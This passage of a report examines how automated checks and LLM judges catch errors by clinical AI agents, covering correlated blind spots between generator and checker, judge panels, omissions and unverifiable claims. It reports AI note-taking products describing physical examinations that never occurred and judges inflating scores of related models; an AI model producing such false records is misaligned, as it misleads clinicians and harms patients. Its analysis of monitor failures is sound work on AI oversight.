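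Some unnecessary blocks improved the results. In the collapsed lung scenario, the checks wrongly blocked one agent's summary four times. The agent then sent a query about the case and finished without a serious error, but it never saved the summary.

The choice of agent affected the rate of serious errors more than the checks did. With access controls only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made serious errors in 7.3% of its attempts, a lower rate than any of the other five agents had with both layers of checks. A Claude model helped draft the scenarios, which may have given Sonnet 5.5 an advantage. Even so, a hospital should probably look for a better agent before spending much on checks for a poor one.

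### How both results can be right

If the fall from 19.4% to 13.2% came entirely from catching errors, the checks in the radiology study would have missed about 68% of errors, compared with 3% in Ghafouri's study. The tasks, agents and checkers all differed, so no single factor explains the gap, but where the errors came from probably matters.

Ghafouri took correct runs and introduced one error into each, which left the evidence against the error in the record. If an agent orders 300 mEq for a patient whose potassium is 3.2, the result and the dosing rule both show the mistake. An agent's own mistakes often happen because something in the record is confusing or false, which can also mislead the checker.

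Ghafouri's data suggest that natural errors are harder for the rules to catch than planted ones. The agents made 1,260 unmodified runs, and the benchmark's grader failed 673 of them. The rules flagged about a quarter of all runs, which works out at roughly 45% of the failed ones, compared with 71% of the planted errors. The comparison is rough because a run can fail the benchmark for reasons the rules were not meant to cover.

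*Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap between detection rates for inserted and natural errors in reports written by people. The language model DeepSeek-R1 caught 94% of the errors that researchers had inserted into 100 reports, and 83% to 89% of those that radiologists had made in ordinary work. The inserted errors were in English reports and the natural ones in Chinese, so language may explain some of the difference.

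How many errors a check catches also depends on whether someone anticipated that kind of error. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) tested this outside medicine, with AI agents that manage computer networks. After an agent changes a network's settings, software collects readings from the equipment into a file, and a language model decides whether the file shows that the change worked.

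The researchers made four altered versions of each of six valid files. One version contained an outdated reading, and another contained a reading that a later one contradicted. In the third, the output came from a command that the file's specification did not include. The fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a device. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 altered files. They assessed each file three times and never changed their verdicts, so repeating the check would not have helped.

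A simple rule-based program rejected all 24 altered files and accepted the six sound ones. But the researchers had written it for exactly these four defects, and they warn that it would not catch others. The result is a good reason to turn every known type of error into a rule. For example, a hospital should compare dates, rather than rely on an LLM judge, to catch an agent presenting last week's potassium result as today's. The test is weaker evidence about LLM judges in general, since it used only two models and all the files came from six originals.

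Suppose an AI system makes 500 wrong potassium orders, and 125 of the errors are of kinds that the developers anticipated. If the checks catch 97% of those 125 and 10% of the other 375, they catch about 159 of the 500, or 32%. The developers could truthfully report a 97% catch rate from tests on the kinds of errors they anticipated, but the hospital would see errors fall by only about a third.

A hospital's decision could depend on which miss rate applies. If the automated checks missed 3% of the 500 wrong orders, 15 would get through, and if they missed 68%, 340 would. A physician who misses 30% would let through 150, which is ten times as many as the checks in the first case and less than half as many in the second.

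### Comparisons with human reviewers

A few studies have compared how well software and people catch the same errors, but none used drug orders placed by an AI agent. Most used errors that people had made or that researchers had planted.

The vendor's preprint is a poor guide to how many errors automated checks catch. Its automated reviewer flagged about four times as many AI-written notes as clinicians did, but according to *One note in three*, the vendor deliberately used two methods of different sensitivity. In the census, researchers had AI models propose possible errors in 565 notes from three commercial products, then had other model runs try to refute them. They repeated the review for a sample of 1,295 candidates with a more lenient instruction about what counts as an error. The share of candidates that survived rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, with the same models and the same evidence.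 An automated checker may therefore report more errors than a physician only because it uses a broader definition of error.

Software can find errors that people have overlooked. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) applied two language models to 28 published cancer treatment guidelines from German-speaking medical societies. One model listed suspected errors, the other filtered the list, and the researchers verified each flag by hand. They found a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline, mostly bad grammar and misspelled medical terms.

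The models also found some substantive errors. One guideline had a mistake in the formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia. The mistake could have made a high-risk patient look low-risk and changed their first treatment. The check cost less than 50 cents per guideline, and a person needed 10 to 15 minutes to verify the results, so it seems well worth doing. But nobody reread the full guidelines for errors the models had missed, so their miss rate is unknown. The models also had to be told to look for errors. When asked to draft an update instead, the models copied an invalid trial number from a published source.

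Zhou and colleagues provide a direct comparison on 120 errors from real radiology reports.

| Reviewer | Errors found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 3% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Doctors from other specialties | 66% | 13% |
| People without medical training | 38% | 17% |

The differences between the model and the radiologists were small enough to be due to chance. They also missed different kinds of errors. The model found 53% of wrongly added content, compared with 84% for the junior radiologists, but was better at finding errors of meaning.

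The test probably favoured the model somewhat. The researchers excluded misdiagnoses and any error that a reader could confirm only by looking at the images, which is where a radiologist has the greatest advantage. They also used language models, including DeepSeek-R1, to help find errors for the reference standard, although a senior radiologist made the final decision. All the reports had been corrected at some point, so errors that nobody at the hospital noticed are probably underrepresented.

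Prescribing errors are closer to the potassium example. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested six pharmacists in Singapore on 40 written cases containing 91 prescribing problems. The pharmacists found 46% of the problems on their own and 61% with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the problems that could cause serious harm, the model alone found 52%, and pharmacists using it found 66%, about one and a half times as many as pharmacists alone.

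Assisted review did better than either the pharmacists or the model alone, but with so few pharmacists the overall differences were not statistically significant. The pharmacists found fewer of the inappropriate doses with the model's help (43%) than without it (52%). The researchers suggest that the model's knowledge of dosing didn't match local practice. A fixed rule containing the hospital's own doses would avoid that problem.

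Little of this evidence concerns errors made by AI systems. One such error is leaving out important information, which LLM judges often miss, as Fox, Markham and colleagues found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). In *CARE*, a small study by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), three clinicians looked for these omissions in AI-written summaries. The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions unaided, and the software flagged 56.7%. When the clinicians worked with the flags, they and the software together covered 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. However, a language model had decided what counted as an omission, and the flags came from a model in the same family, which may have raised the software's score.

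In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians flagged errors in 57 of 100 AI-drafted replies to patients, while two versions of an LLM checker flagged 43 and 36. The physicians flagged more errors of clinical reasoning, and the software flagged more unclear writing. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) describes a similar weakness in clinical notes, where models often overlooked subtle inconsistencies of cause and effect that physicians noticed, such as a treatment that didn't fit earlier measurements of blood flow. But the study of patient messages had no independent standard for which flags were right, so the physicians may have caught errors that the software missed, or they may have objected to messages that were fine.

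## What if the checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks?

Language models are trained on much of the same text, so an AI checker may overlook the mistakes an AI generator tends to make. Two systems' errors are correlated if they occur on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Correlated errors are a serious objection to automated verification, because a checker can do well in tests and still miss many of the errors it is meant to catch.

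### How a shared blind spot changes the numbers

Suppose an AI system gets 500 of 10,000 potassium orders wrong, and 100 of those errors come from a blind spot it shares with its checker. For example, they might both fail to reduce the dose for patients whose kidneys are failing. The checker misses 90% of these shared errors and 10% of the rest.

| Source of error | Wrong orders | Missed by one checker | Missed by two checkers |
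|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400 | 40 | 4 |
| Shared blind spot | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Total | 500 | 130 | 85 |

One checker misses 26% of errors overall, and 1.3% of all orders are errors that it misses. A hospital that had tested the checker only on ordinary errors would have expected 0.5%.

The hospital might add a second checker of the same kind and hold an order if either one flags it. Most of the 130 errors that got past the first checker come from the blind spot, which the second checker shares, so the second misses 85 of the 130. That leaves errors in 0.85% of orders. If the two checkers failed independently, the second would miss only 26% of the 130, leaving 34 errors, or 0.34% of orders. The actual rate is two and a half times that.

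Each additional checker helps less than the one before. Nine checkers would still miss 39 wrong orders, all from the blind spot. If each checker also independently flagged 3% of correct orders, the nine together would flag 24% of them.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on using AI to write, defend and attack software, gives the general formula:

escaped error rate = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

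Both averages are taken over all cases. The covariance is positive if the checker is weakest on the cases where the generator is weakest, and zero if their weaknesses are unrelated.

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 orders in the example are for patients with failing kidneys, and the generator gets half of those wrong. If the hospital planted errors in randomly chosen orders, the checker would miss 90% of those in the kidney patients' orders and 10% of the rest, or 11.6% on average. Multiplying by the generator's 5% error rate predicts that 0.58% of orders will have errors the checker misses. The rate in this example is 1.3%, and the covariance accounts for the difference of 0.72 percentage points.

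Ghanem suggests measuring how far two systems are from independence by dividing the actual rate by the predicted one. A ratio of 1 would mean that they fail independently, and here the ratio is about 2.2. Multiplying 5% by 26% also gives the actual rate, because the 26% is the miss rate on the generator's own errors.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1970s, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once, and using the majority's output. The promised reliability of this method, called N-version programming, depended on the versions failing independently.

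*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before running on a million more.

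The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 126 tests, given their failure rates. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students were told not to discuss the project, and the programs that failed on the same inputs came from both universities. Four programs wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two possible arrangements. A competent person could easily make these mistakes without having seen anyone else's work.

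Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why this should happen. Some inputs are harder than others, so the share of programs that fail varies from input to input. For two programs chosen at random:

chance that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across inputs

They illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half of the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% for independent coins. The coins don't influence each other, but they share the condition, just as two programs share the input.

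Variation in difficulty between inputs matters most when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes at most a tenth of programs to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail less than once in a billion runs. With the variation in difficulty, reaching that rate would take 17 programs.

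If more than half of all programs would get an input wrong, a majority vote is more likely to get it wrong as the panel grows. A majority vote of three of the potassium checkers would miss 97 of the 100 errors from the shared blind spot, compared with 90 for one checker. It would miss fewer of the ordinary errors, though.

Knight and Leveson's experiment used students and one small program, and they were careful not to conclude that voting is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Five coding systems running various models produced 48 programs in three programming languages that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

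Using a different programming language often didn't change which inputs a program failed on. The researchers could compare failures for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points where the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very poor program accounted for over half of the single-program failures. Without it, the average would have been about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting one program that better testing might have excluded. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times because two of their members were wrong on the same inputs.

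### Language models give the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using over 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In a larger dataset with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

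Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. A hospital may therefore not solve the problem by buying a more accurate checker.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two people who both answered wrongly would also agree more than a third of the time. The answer key may contain mistakes too, and two models that both gave the true answer would then count as sharing an error.

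Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The marking model scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It often inflated scores even more for models from its own company.

A hospital that relied on an AI checker to compare generators could therefore choose the worse one. Suppose generator A makes the 500 errors described above, of which the checker finds 370. Generator B makes 450 errors and shares no blind spot with the checker, which finds 405. A appears better because its measured error rate is 3.7%, compared with 4.05% for B. But the checker misses 130 of A's errors and only 45 of B's.

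### How much a panel of judges is worth

Developers often use several LLM judges and count their votes. A standard statistical formula estimates how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

effective number of judges = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent judges if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance by n, but correlated votes share part of their error, and averaging can't remove that part. The effective number of judges can't exceed 1/ρ, however many are on the panel.

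*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the effective number of judges was 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

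All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, so the other eight judges added almost no accuracy. A simulation with the same error rates but independent votes predicted about 94%. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about one time in 11. A hospital that sends only split votes to a physician would never send her those unanimous errors.

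Eckhardt and Lee's explanation was that some inputs are hard for everyone. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, but that explained only about 7% of the shortfall in accuracy, or 14% with finer groups. The models seem to share difficulties that people don't have. For example, they often reported a contradiction where most people found none.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two AI responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between judges was lower, at 0.206, and the ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

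Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. In a wider comparison, strong models from different companies had about as many errors in common (0.42) as three Gemini models had with one another (0.40). A checker from another company may therefore be much less independent than it appears.

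A strong and a weak model, on the other hand, had almost unrelated errors (0.07). Adding five weaker judges to a panel of six strong ones raised the panel's effective number from 1.88 to 3.83 and its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three strong judges from different companies were more accurate, at 93.3%, despite having the lowest effective number of all.

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. A hospital would do better to look at how often two checkers are wrong together. If both have an error rate e:

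chance that both are wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e)

Two judges with an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, roughly that of the three strong models, would both be wrong on 4.8% of cases. Two judges with an error rate of 34% and a correlation of 0.20, like the smaller models, would both be wrong on 16%. The strong pair shares far fewer errors despite being much less independent, so choosing judges with a lower correlation helps only if the loss of accuracy is small enough.

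An average correlation can also fail to reveal a group of judges that share a weakness. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

### Dangerous errors that medical models share

Models also share clinically serious errors. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 written multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if someone acted on them. The researchers call choosing one of these answers a high-risk error.

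Without reference material, the models made high-risk errors on 12% of questions on average. On each of the 15 worst questions, 53% to 97% of the models made such an error. These 15 questions were 7.5% of the test but produced nearly half of the high-risk errors. On the worst question, 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk answer and the other was also wrong, so no panel of these models could have reached the right answer by voting.

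Wind and colleagues also tried four panels of three models each. On average, all three members gave the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions. If their errors were independent, three models with the average error rate of 26.5% would all be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and they would often give different wrong answers. On average, the panels did slightly worse than their best member.

Running the same model repeatedly didn't expose these errors either. The researchers measured a model's confidence by how consistent its answers were. Confidence averaged 95% for correct answers and 88% for high-risk errors. A hospital that escalated only inconsistent answers would therefore miss most of the high-risk errors.

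The questions were text-only and the models were ones that hospitals could run themselves, so stronger commercial systems might get some of the 15 right. Different questions may be hardest for the next generation of models, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that those models will tend to get the same questions wrong as each other.

### Does review by a different model help?

These studies mostly measure how often models give the same wrong answers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested error detection directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of software, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Several models reviewed them, including Claude in new sessions where it couldn't see the original conversation.

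Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the 150 planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Using a different model for one review clearly helped, but this may be because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer. GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude on its own, and the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

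Even the mixed pair's misses were not fully independent. Claude missed 94 of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65.

A different model can also raise new false alarms. About 9% of the false alarms from the other companies' models came from gaps in their knowledge, usually when they flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. In medicine, a checker with older training data might similarly object to a new drug.

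The experiment has several weaknesses. An automated program decided which errors each review had found, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. More importantly for a hospital, the errors were planted, so the results can't show whether Claude tends to miss the mistakes it makes naturally. Using a different model as the checker is a reasonable precaution if that model is at least as good, but a weaker model from another company is probably a poor choice.

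### People and rules as the second check

Supporters of automated checks can reply that human errors are correlated too. Human programmers made the correlated errors in Knight and Leveson's study. Amoei and colleagues note that in mammography, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. A physician who reads the same misleading letter as the AI can be misled in the same way.

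People seem to be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli's effective number for people was between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the answer most people gave was treated as correct, so a mistake made by most people would not have counted as a mistake.

People and models tend to make different mistakes. According to Amoei and colleagues, Zöller and colleagues (2025) compared physicians and language models on the same 2,133 written cases and found that the physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. This suggests that people add something models don't, which is an argument for keeping human review.

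Even a mediocre human reviewer can catch more of the remaining errors than a second checker that shares the first one's mistakes. Suppose a physician misses 30% of wrong potassium orders, whatever their cause. Reviewing alone, she misses 150 of the 500, slightly more than the checker's 130. But if she reviews the orders the checker passed, she misses only 39 of those 130, whereas the second checker misses 85. She would be the better second reviewer unless she missed more than 65% of the remaining errors.

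That could happen, because people search less carefully after a machine has flagged nothing. She would also have to search more than 9,000 orders to find about 90 errors, and delegated search is supposed to spare her that work.

Rules offer a cheaper way to get a different kind of check. A program that recalculates a dose from the lab result has no training data in common with the generator. If the hospital added a rule about kidney function that caught all 100 errors from the shared blind spot, the checker would miss only the 40 ordinary errors, and the escaped error rate would fall from 1.3% to 0.4%. That one rule would catch more of the blind-spot errors than eight extra checkers, but someone has to know about the blind spot before they can write it.

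The theory supports mixing methods. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods, and showed that this diversity makes simultaneous failures less likely. If each method is strong where the other is weak, their failures are negatively correlated, and the two fail together less often than independent methods would. In a small example, Ghafouri's rules and judges together missed about 3% of the planted errors, compared with the 3.8% expected if their misses had been independent.

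Ghanem argues that analysis by fixed rules and mathematical proof that a program meets its specification can restore independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. Rules can also repeat a mistake in the document they are based on. If the hospital gives the same incorrect dosing protocol to both the generator and the person who writes the rules, the wrong dose will pass every check.

External data can also keep models from making the same mistakes. When Wind and colleagues gave the models a short clinical explanation with each question, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1% and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. However, the clinicians who wrote the explanations knew the correct answers. With passages retrieved automatically from a radiology reference site, accuracy rose only to 76.0% and high-risk errors fell only to 9.6%. Retrieval helps a checker most when it finds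 the right passage, and two models that search the same source may retrieve the same unhelpful one.

### Independence can disappear on contact

Two reviewers who would make different mistakes on their own can make the same ones if one sees the other's answer first. In a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), cited by Amoei and colleagues, a model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

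The percentages come from a small analysis done after the trial. The 48% is not an error rate, because repeating a correct diagnosis does no harm. But a physician learns very little from a second opinion that repeats the first, and she may take the agreement as confirmation.

In that trial the model followed a clinician. A checker that reads another model's draft could follow the draft in the same way. Suppose the potassium checker accepted the draft's dose in half of cases and worked as before in the rest. It would miss 250 of the 500 errors because it accepted the draft, and 26% of the other 250, or 315 in total. The escaped error rate would rise from 1.3% to 3.15%, even though the checker could still calculate doses as well as before.

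One remedy is to have the checker work from the patient's record before it sees the draft. It can look up the potassium level, calculate a dose of 30 mEq, and save that answer. A simple program can then compare the saved answer with the order.

This is harder with a discharge summary, because two good summaries may differ in almost every sentence, so the checker has to read the draft to know which claims to check. Software can still limit the draft's influence by giving the checker one claim at a time, as VeriFact does, and by withholding the generator's reasoning. But this works only for claims that the patient's record can confirm or contradict.

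## Which claims can no automated check confirm?

An automated checker can recalculate a potassium dose because the lab result is in the record, but it can't confirm that a patient "takes no potassium supplements" if nobody has recorded which tablets the patient takes at home. Clinical drafts contain many claims that software can't confirm, for several different reasons.

### Five kinds of unverifiable claim

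No automated check can confirm a claim about an event that nobody recorded. "Abdomen soft, no tenderness" reports what a physician's hands felt, and "denies chest pain" reports what the patient told her. *One note in three* found that two of three commercial AI products included physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said aloud that an examination would normally come next but wasn't possible, and the note still described the patient's rash under "physical examination". The researchers could tell this was false because they had the transcript. In a hospital that keeps only the finished note, the entry would look like a record of an ordinary examination.

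Omissions are harder to spot because every sentence in the draft can be true. A summary might leave out an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin that the patient mentioned during the visit. A checker could find the allergy in a transcript, if there is one. But if the physician never asked about allergies, no document would contain the missing fact.

A claim can also match its source and still be false because the source is wrong. Suppose a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy because someone mistook a viral rash for a drug reaction ten years ago. A draft that avoids penicillin will pass every comparison with the record, and the patient will get a second-choice drug. The misleading letters in the radiology study caused errors in the same way. AI can add to this problem. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) examines how AI-written notes affect the models that later read them.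 If a physician signs a note describing an examination that never happened, software may later use that note to confirm another note.

No automated check can confirm a prediction when it is made, because the outcome isn't known yet. Software can confirm that a risk score uses the right inputs, but not that a patient can safely go home tonight. Some predictions can't be confirmed later either. If a physician prescribes a blood thinner because an AI system predicts a stroke, and the patient has no stroke, nobody can tell whether the drug prevented it or the prediction was wrong. A hospital can test predictions in groups, for example by counting how many of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% had the event, but this measures the system's overall reliability and doesn't identify the individual patients it was wrong about.

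Finally, some claims depend on what a patient values. Whether dialysis is right for an 84-year-old depends partly on whether he would accept three hospital visits a week for a chance of living longer. His wishes may be on record, but he may have changed his mind since. Liu and colleagues argue more broadly that documents can confirm the facts a model cites but not how it weighs them. They note that doctors record diagnoses but not the hypotheses they rejected, so even a good record contains little reasoning to compare with the model's.

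### Why a more capable checker doesn't help

Suppose two patients have a potassium level of 3.2 and identical records, but one of them takes potassium tablets that nobody has recorded. An order for 30 mEq is right for one and wrong for the other. A checker that works from the record receives the same input in both cases, so it can't treat them differently. If its verdicts vary at random, the chance of a warning is still the same:

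if evidence with the error = evidence without it, then chance of a flag with the error = chance of a flag without it

Ghafouri states this for judges of clinical AI agents, and it holds however capable the judge is. It also means that, for cases like these, the miss rate is 1 minus the false alarm rate. A checker that flags 3% of the correct orders will catch 3% of the wrong ones, and to catch 90% of the wrong ones it would have to flag 90% of the correct ones too.

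*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a test on a simulated customer support desk. Mohammadi planted one fault in each of 300 runs by an automated agent. In 200 of them, the fault left the reply to the customer unchanged. For example, the agent issued a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. A language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. In all 151 pairs that Mohammadi could compare, the model gave the same verdict, confidence and explanation for both runs.

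When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. This worked because the software had logged the steps, just as Ghafouri's judges improved once they could see more than the final answer. Showing a checker more of the record helps only if the record contains the evidence. Nobody logged the patient's tablets, so the checker would do no better with the whole record than with one page.

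The argument applies only to a checker with fixed evidence, and Mohammadi notes that it doesn't cover judges that can use tools or look things up. A checker with access to pharmacy data might find a potassium prescription. The argument also requires the evidence to be exactly the same in both cases, but unrecorded facts often leave traces, such as a potassium level that rises faster than the hospital's doses can explain. A good checker will detect traces that a poor one misses. It might also flag every patient on a drug that people often combine with potassium tablets. That would direct attention to a higher-risk group, but it wouldn't identify which of those patients take the tablets.

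### Omissions

If a patient mentions an allergy in the transcript but the clinical note leaves it out, a checker can in principle find the omission. Current LLM judges mostly miss such omissions. Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of clinical notes, each containing a sound note and a copy with one planted error. The error was a missing fact that the transcript established in 298 of the copies, and something added or altered in the other 202.

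The researchers tried eight designs for the judge, varying whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. They measured how often the judge rated the flawed copy below the original, counting ties as half, so that guessing would score 50%. The designs scored 79% to 94% on added or altered content and 50% to 63% on omissions. When the judges assessed one note at a time, as they would in a hospital, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones.

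Fox and colleagues argue that omissions are hard for a judge to detect because they leave no text to check. A judge can compare a false sentence with the transcript, but it has no such starting point when asked whether anything is missing. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did everything in a single prompt with more room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. The single-prompt version caught only 59% of the omissions rated critical.

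These rates did not hold for real notes from commercial products, where false alarms rose to 22% for the first version and 44% for the second. After the researchers reset the second version's threshold, it caught 32% of notes with omissions at a false alarm rate of about 5%.

Both versions nearly always failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the first version caught none and the second caught four. Whether these count as omissions is debatable, since a careful reader could still find the fact. But in about 90% of the cases the researchers built, the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a hurried reader may not look.

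People are not especially good at catching omissions either. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, and a similar share of factual errors. So even if physicians don't share the judges' particular weakness, they may not catch more omissions than the best automated methods. The tasks were too different to settle this, and Fox and colleagues didn't test people on the notes used in their own study. They also sell evaluation tools and designed one of the two methods, although the results they report for it are unflattering.

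It is also hard to say what a complete document should contain. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with clinicians on chatbot answers to medical questions. An answer was incomplete if it left out something the patient needed to stay safe. The judges could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones. Given one of each, they would have ranked them correctly 49% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, the instructions and the set of questions. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

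Even when an AI judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they identified the same omission in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't tell her to avoid weights that could fall on her abdomen. The judge flagged missing advice on when to stop and seek care, and the absence of any mention of conditions such as preeclampsia that make the exercise unsafe. Both objections seem reasonable, so some of the disagreement probably comes from different standards rather than the judge's inability to detect gaps. The strongest judge, GPT-5 Mini, is now well behind the best models, and it was also used to decide whether the two sets of reasons matched.

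### When agreement means little

A wrong entry in a record often spreads. If six notes mention a heart attack, the claim looks well supported, even if five of the authors copied it from the first note. A checker should count the original and its copies as one source.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can count a second paper on the same clinical trial as independent evidence. In one case, about the migraine prevention drug erenumab, GPT-5.5 received the main report of a trial called STRIVE and then either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of a separate trial, ARISE. When the researchers asked which of the two came from an independent study, the model chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when they asked it in separate sessions to assess the evidence for the drug, it counted the second STRIVE paper as independent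 support in all five attempts. It did the same for two other treatments, for a total of 15 out of 15 attempts.

The model recognized exact repeats, so it wasn't simply counting documents. In two further cases, the researchers labelled each report with its trial and told the model to combine evidence by trial. The model's error rate then fell from four attempts in five to none, and it still gave weight to the independent trial. Two smaller models still made the mistake every time. The study had too few cases to show how common the problem is, but it suggests that hospitals could label copied text with the note it came from.

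Checkers can also agree because they all misinterpret the same sentence. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* separates a claim from the version of it that a tool tests. The tool's result can be reliable for that version but irrelevant to what the claim's author meant. In the paper's example, the claim was that the largest value of a certain mathematical function is 0.37. The value is about 0.3679, so the claim is true if 0.37 is rounded and false if it is exact. The software tested both readings and got opposite results, and only the claim's author could say which reading was intended.

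Suppose a physician dictates "repeat potassium in the morning", meaning the blood test. If the generator drafts an order for a second dose and every checker misreads the phrase the same way, the patient, dose and unit will all pass. The paper warns that a claim misread identically by every tool "will look clean", and that only someone who knows what was meant will notice. It cites a proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation of mathematical text into formal language is faithful. That result probably matters less in a hospital, where an order form with separate entries for tests and drugs would prevent this particular mistake, although free text would still allow it.

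### Would a human reviewer do any better?

People often can't confirm these claims either, and in those cases it would be unfair to hold this against software. A pharmacist or night resident who wasn't in the room has the same record as the checker, so the argument about unchanged evidence applies to both. The patient and the physician who saw them have evidence beyond the record because they were in the room.

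| Claim or error | Person or software with only the record | Physician who was present | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Abdomen soft, no tenderness" | Can't confirm | Can confirm | Knows whether it hurt |
| "Takes no potassium tablets" | Can't confirm | Knows only what he told her | Can confirm |
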